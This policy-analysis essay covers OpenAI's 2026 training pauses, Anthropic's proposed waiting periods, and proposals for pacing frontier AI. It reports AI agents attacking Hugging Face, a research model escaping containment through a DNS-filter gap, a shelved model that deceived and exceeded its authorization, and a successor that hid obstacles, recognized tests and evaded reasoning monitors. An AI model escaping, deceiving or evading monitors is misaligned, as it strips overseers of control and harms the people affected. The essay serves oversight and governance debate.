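| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met them | No end date given; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks |
| August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | No end date given |
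| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing the most capable models, and running them with tools | Sales and product launches | 11 days |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work towards GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 replaced it about seven weeks later |

### August: a test result and an attack

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI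 to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had written this trigger down in advance, which makes it much clearer than "close to AGI".

The two-week pause had less definite causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited both the Astra finding and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Altman told reporters that no single event had decided the pause. According to Yang in the Chinese report *OpenAI Keeps Frontier Model Training on Hold*, models were improving faster than researchers had expected, and several observations had shown some degree of misalignment. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the agents intended, but had not used them in the test that led to the attack because it underestimated the model.

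The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI did not announce a pause in pretraining. It told the public about the two-week pause after it had ended, though Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment there, said things were still far from normal. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that the models were aligned. It does not appear to have ever said whether that run went ahead.

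OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model it had ever placed at that level. In practice, this rating meant that a model needed stronger safeguards before OpenAI could sell it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had not published an earlier release date, so the safety work may have delayed Astra by four weeks or not at all. According to the Chinese report *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026), Altman had said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

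### September: the escape

On 20 September a research model was trying to answer a question inside a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filter for DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

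The August safeguards should have prevented most of this. OpenAI had written that it was designing its networks so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet on its own. It had also told staff to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. But some of these measures were still partly in place, and OpenAI had ended the August pause before closing the kind of security hole that caused the next pause.

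This time OpenAI paused more of its work, abandoned the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with more alignment work. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. OpenAI kept selling AI during the pause, and launched its new personal assistant on 29 September while training of its best models was still paused.

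### The model that failed and the one that passed

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Journal's account that the model deceived more and had more trouble staying within its authorization.

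Persistence is a large part of an agent's value to customers. An agent that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more jobs, but sometimes the obstacle is a rule. OpenAI therefore held back a model partly because of a trait its customers would have liked, and did so before any customer was harmed. I think this was its most impressive decision in these months.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed, as did a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.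 The standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet seems to have been roughly the alignment of the model already on sale. If a company only requires each model to be about as well aligned as the last, the danger can grow, because the new model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

### Who could confirm any of it?

Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. The training pauses were much harder to confirm, and their dates are uncertain. In its November account, OpenAI said the second pause began on 20 September, but the Associated Press, in a story carried by KQED, reported that the company decided on it on Friday 25 September, which would make it about six days long. Reuters reported that the escape happened on 2 September.

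Liu reports that some commenters suspected marketing, and that others feared laboratories would learn to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. A bad training run doesn't explain August well, since Astra turned out to be a very strong model. It is harder to rule out for GPT-6.1, because nobody outside OpenAI could compare that model with its predecessor.

Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research confirmed some of the faults. When they began their three weeks inside OpenAI, they found nobody was monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. Their work covered the monitoring system as it stood in July, so it cannot show whether the later pauses were complete. In November OpenAI announced a pilot for the embedded evaluators Altman had promised, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than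 the "employee level" access he had described.

California sued OpenAI that month over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their test environments. The court may learn more, because it can order the company to hand over internal records.

### Did releases slow down?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them.

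The release dates give this claim limited support.

| Interval in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) to GPT-6 Astra (3 September), with GPT-5.6 Sol in between | 18 to 22 weeks, or 9 to 11 per release |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned (October) | 4 to 8 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | 10 to 11 weeks |

OpenAI released flagships about as often after August as before it, but it was two to six weeks behind its own plan with a successor to GPT-6 Astra. If its research was speeding up, the gaps between releases would have shrunk without the new requirements, so it could have kept its earlier pace and still been late. Capability gained per month would be a better measure than weeks between releases, because a company chooses its own version numbers and the step from 5.6 to 6 may have been much larger than the step from 6 to 6.2.

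OpenAI continued other launches. Its *Safety* news page has a 5 November entry for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for work in cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI had judged Astra to be Critical.

### What kind of slowing was this?

OpenAI's August post, which has "pacing" in its title, mostly describes pauses. The company stopped particular kinds of work after an attack, a worrying test result and an escape, and resumed when it judged that it had fixed enough. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested limiting how fast compute or capability could grow, but these measures set no such limit. Once training resumed, the rules did not prevent the company from going faster than before to catch up.

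The pauses were also short, totaling 25 days in the roughly 15 weeks from the start of August to mid-November. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped on those days, the company would have progressed at about 77% of its usual speed over that period. Amodei thought a swarm able to take over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away, and pausing that often would add only two to four months. The actual delay is shorter because much of the research continued, although the hold on the largest run would lengthen it.

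Monitoring is a greater burden than a pause in the long run, because it continues after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about 83% of the power for the work. But OpenAI's total capacity grew more than fourfold in 2025, and growth at that rate would make up the difference in six or seven weeks.

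A defender of OpenAI could argue, with good reason, that such stops are the most useful kind. OpenAI stopped when it found things it did not understand, as Altman told the Senate in 2023 he expected it would. People knew what to fix during each pause, which answers Amodei's old question about the extra time. OpenAI also made real repairs. A system called Control Room can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, down from two and a half hours in September, and the models also stop if Control Room itself goes down.

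OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals, although it was already behind Anthropic in revenue and its losses were growing. According to Liu, OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the company has not said how large it was. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Chips that researchers could not use may therefore have earned money serving customers, which would have offset some of the cost.

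A company that stops only on evidence depends on someone noticing that evidence. OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face. One of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government health portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

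The rule also penalizes a company for looking carefully. Suppose two companies each have two escapes in a quarter and have promised to stop for 11 days after any escape they find. The one with good monitors finds both and stops for 22 days, almost a quarter of its time, while the other finds neither and doesn't stop at all. And as models get better at evading monitors, both companies will pause less often, when they should pause more. Outside evaluators who look for escapes themselves would help a lot. A limit on the rate of progress would avoid the problem, because it applies whether or not anybody has found a fault.

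OpenAI has moved part of the way from stopping after accidents to requiring evidence of safety beforehand. On 28 September, midway through its second pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a system's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The speed of training would then depend on the speed of safety work. OpenAI conceded that full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, were still an aspiration.

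### From pauses to a shared limit

Over these months, Altman shifted from saying what OpenAI would do by itself to saying what every laboratory should do. In August he said that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, and that OpenAI would act if capabilities outran safety. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, he raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and the next day he endorsed Amodei's essay. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. In October, OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed "pacing the frontier" among the company's aims and promised concrete proposals soon.

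On November 23, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted limits for the whole industry. A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future.

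This is much closer to the 2023 suggestion than any of the pauses were, and it includes a unit of measurement, which the 2023 suggestion lacked. Pachocki's unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely words each time would get the same score. An inspector with access to a model could calculate its perplexity quickly, using text that the model had never seen.

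Perplexity is a poor way to compare models with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next word worse than even quite small language models, so by this measure AI passed human level years ago. Perplexity also mainly tracks pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make a model a far better agent without improving its text prediction. The runs OpenAI paused in August and September were reinforcement learning runs, so a limit on perplexity alone might not have restrained either of them.

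Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would cover some of that gap. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. In May 2023 they had at least proposed an international agency to do the checking.

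## November 2026: Anthropic delays a model and sets a waiting period

On 30 November 2026, the same day Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how far AI may exceed people, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In September he had asked companies to slow down without saying by how much. He now proposed a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and said Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait of its own. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

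### The law Amodei wants

Amodei based his outline on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would limit how soon a new model could improve its successors.
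5. Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying stronger models without matching gains in safety and security.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The government could stop these companies from training or using a model internally, as well as from selling it. In June, Amodei had asked only for government power over releases. Lifland supports the broader power but expects officials to face contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

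The newest part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and wanted a principled line between its two ends. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which he thought might soon be possible and would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt.

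But the waiting period doesn't limit how much a model may help once it ends. On the 91st day, a company could give that model the whole job of designing, training and testing the next one. The wait alone would slow full recursive self-improvement but not prevent it. To prevent it, regulators would have to use their power to block training, or the law would have to specify which decisions must stay with people.

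The fifth principle would hold back only companies whose safety work had fallen behind. That gives them a good reason to do the work, because those who finish first can move on first. But the principle requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, which is getting harder as models learn to recognize tests. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap without deciding how safe a model is, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike, and better algorithms would weaken it over time.

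Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Zuckerberg had argued in September that liability already gave companies a strong reason to be careful. Amodei replied that liability alone could not ensure safety, and Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Amodei, strongly agreed with him on both points.

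### What Anthropic did without a law

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can still use it during that time.

That exemption is sensible but will be hard to police. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for. If a new model found a similar method during the wait, capability researchers could read the results the next day.

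Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could keep using the current models.

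Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This could slow Anthropic more than the late start. Claude already writes most of the company's code, so the people who decide what to try next are harder to replace than those who implement it.

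Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that the pause delayed some launches. Pausing releases alone would do little to slow research, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

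OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed an attack and an escape. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. Nolan reports that rumors had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown.

Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. So although no accident preceded these steps, there was a measured warning, and slowing down in response to one is better than waiting for something to go wrong.

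Amodei called the steps experiments and hoped to formalize them over time, so Anthropic can lengthen the 14-day waiting period, as he said it might, or drop it. In February it had dropped a stricter commitment that was part of its formal policy.

### What a wait of 14, 60 or 90 days would do

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, and each model has to help build the next. If all research stopped during the waiting period, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 16% longer, and a 90-day wait would double it.

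In practice, people would keep doing research with the previous model during the wait. If that research goes at a fraction *r* of the speed it would reach with the new model, a wait of *W* days delays research by only *W*(1 − *r*) days. The last column of the table assumes *r* = 0.8, a value invented for illustration.

| Wait | Cycle if research stops | Increase | Increase if research continues at four-fifths speed |
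|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 104 days | 16% | 3% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 67% | 13% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 100% | 20% |

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait has more effect when AI research is moving faster. If each model doubled the speed of research, *r* would be a half, and a 14-day wait would lengthen the 90-day cycle by 8% instead of 3%. The wait also has more effect when cycles are shorter. If research stopped during a 14-day wait, a company that could build a model in 30 days would need 44 days, or 47% longer.

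The wait also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. The limit is 26 times with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days, and four with 90 days. This wouldn't matter much to a company that released a model every three months anyway, but it would prevent each model from improving the next within days, which is the kind of runaway process that Amodei fears most.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tried the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the research group for which Lifland writes. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with a model only slightly behind the newest. Lifland's own projections were similar:

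| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The two analyses draw on the same group's forecasting work, so their agreement does not show that the forecasts are right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Congress could hardly pass a law that quickly, and Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that produced many small improvements might argue that none was significant.

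Even the generous estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The 126 days from a 60-day wait are about a third of a year. The waiting period was only one of his five principles, so capability thresholds or an agreement with China would have to provide most of the remaining time.

A wait also helps with testing, however much it slows research. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a model behaves that badly in its first two weeks, its developer has a chance to notice before researchers trust it with their code. On 11 November, annawang (2026) proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that developers start with a ten-day wait and perhaps work up to 90 days, because the problems of more capable models, such as those that appear only in swarms or over long tasks,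 take longer to find.

### Six weeks and a lead of a few months

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and fell back by the full six weeks, it would lose nearly half its lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique published the day before the essay, argued that Anthropic was unlikely to end up with even a month of lead to use for safety work. Losing six weeks would eliminate a lead that short.

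Lifland estimates a much smaller effect, with the late start delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so the run that begins in January can use whatever the staff and Claude discover in the meantime. If better algorithms make each chip four times as useful every year, as Amodei guessed in January 2025, six weeks of discoveries are equivalent to about 17% more computing power. The chips reserved for the run can also do other work until it starts.

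The two claims are compatible, because Amodei was describing the business Anthropic might lose from the delay and Lifland was describing how much it delays danger. A company that releases a model six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if its research has barely slowed. For anyone who wants AI development as a whole to slow down, that is little benefit for the business lost.

A longer wait would create a similar problem for Anthropic if it acted alone. Suppose a rival with no wait started three months behind, and both companies built a model every 90 days. If research stopped during a 60-day wait, the rival would overtake Anthropic during the second cycle. If research continued at four-fifths speed, the wait would slow Anthropic by only 12 days per cycle, and its lead would last for seven cycles. How much of its lead Anthropic loses and how much it slows AI both depend on the difference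 between the new model and the old one, so Anthropic cannot slow AI much without also losing much of its lead.

### The stock market and the November models

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. OpenAI had postponed its own listing, citing safety work, but Anthropic went ahead and took on shareholders who would want it to grow.

Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. The pause in general releases must therefore have begun after that launch or allowed it.

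Anthropic delayed pretraining just after it had put the leading model on sale. The delayed model had not begun even this first stage of training, so customers would not miss it for months. A company gives up less by slowing down at such a moment than it would when behind. But a company that is ahead is also the one with a lead to use, and Amodei had long argued that a lead should be used to allow more caution.

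Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, The Straits Times reported. One morning's trading is not enough to establish why. Some investors may have thought the delay would cost little, while others may have thought careful development would protect the company from an accident or a harsh law.

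The listing made Amodei's words somewhat more binding, since shareholders could sue if Anthropic announced a delay and then secretly trained the model. Anthropic could still end the delay openly.

### Rivals, officials and safety researchers

After OpenAI called for limits the same day, Axios updated the headline of *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) to say that OpenAI was echoing Amodei's request for guardrails. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI with suggesting perplexity as a measure of capability. Both companies now wanted thresholds that depended on safety, so they had more to negotiate about than in September.

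By contrast, Constantin notes that a day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models' performance. Anthropic's 14-day wait puts it at a greater disadvantage if rivals advertise what it says it will postpone.

Amodei thinks that rivals copy good practices. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for whoever is in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that it draws competitors into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to improve safety, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". A waiting period is a fair test of Amodei's theory because it's easy to describe and, at 14 days,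 easy to copy. If no rival adopts one, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

The companies accepted deadlines from the White House task force on 3 December, but none of those deadlines limited how soon a new model could work on its successor. Amodei's law is more likely to pass in the Democratic Congress that meets in January, though President Trump could veto it.

That may be late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) took METR's November report on Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away if nobody intervened. He wanted a pause or much more aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He thought campaigners should pressure the laboratories and California, because federal action would probably require an incident about ten times as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

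Anthropic's relations with safety campaigners were already poor. Nolan reports that days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke to them.

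Lifland responded more favorably to the essay. He welcomed the waiting period, partly because it would give companies practice at waiting, and asked for a longer one. His colleagues had suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier be allowed to help with AI research, a wait three times as long as the maximum in Amodei's range.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the pledge. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85. That figure is about right on the earlier assumptions, since a 14-day wait would slow the car to 78 if research stopped and to 87 if it continued at four-fifths speed. He calculated that if six more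 generations of Claude remained before people lost control, the pledge would delay that loss of control by at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that.

Häggström's deeper objection is that anyone on course to destroy the world has a moral duty to take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but adopts a wait of only 14 days for Anthropic alone. He could give Anthropic's usual answer, that holding back alone only changes who is ahead, but that would also justify not waiting at all, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped at 14 days.

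### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether Anthropic puts a new frontier model on general sale, but the rest of the plan happens inside the company. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could confirm that staff had changed roles and that no large pretraining run had started before January. They would find it harder to judge whether the extra weeks had made the next model safer, because Anthropic sets its own standard for that.

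The 14-day wait raises the practical questions of when it starts and who is using the model. Training has no natural end, since developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at many points and often continue training from them. A company could also start the wait early by declaring a model finished, then improve it during the wait.

Annawang's proposal deals with the first question. The developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The auditor could therefore establish the date without receiving the model. The rule would compare each checkpoint with the last model that had completed its wait, so a company could not avoid it by making a series of small improvements.

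A hash proves that a model existed on a certain day, but it doesn't show how anyone used the model afterwards. To check that, an evaluator would need to see records of which model ran on which chips and for whom, and to know that the records were complete. METR and Redwood Research had shown that agents could evade OpenAI's own monitoring, so even an embedded evaluator might miss a model that had started work early.
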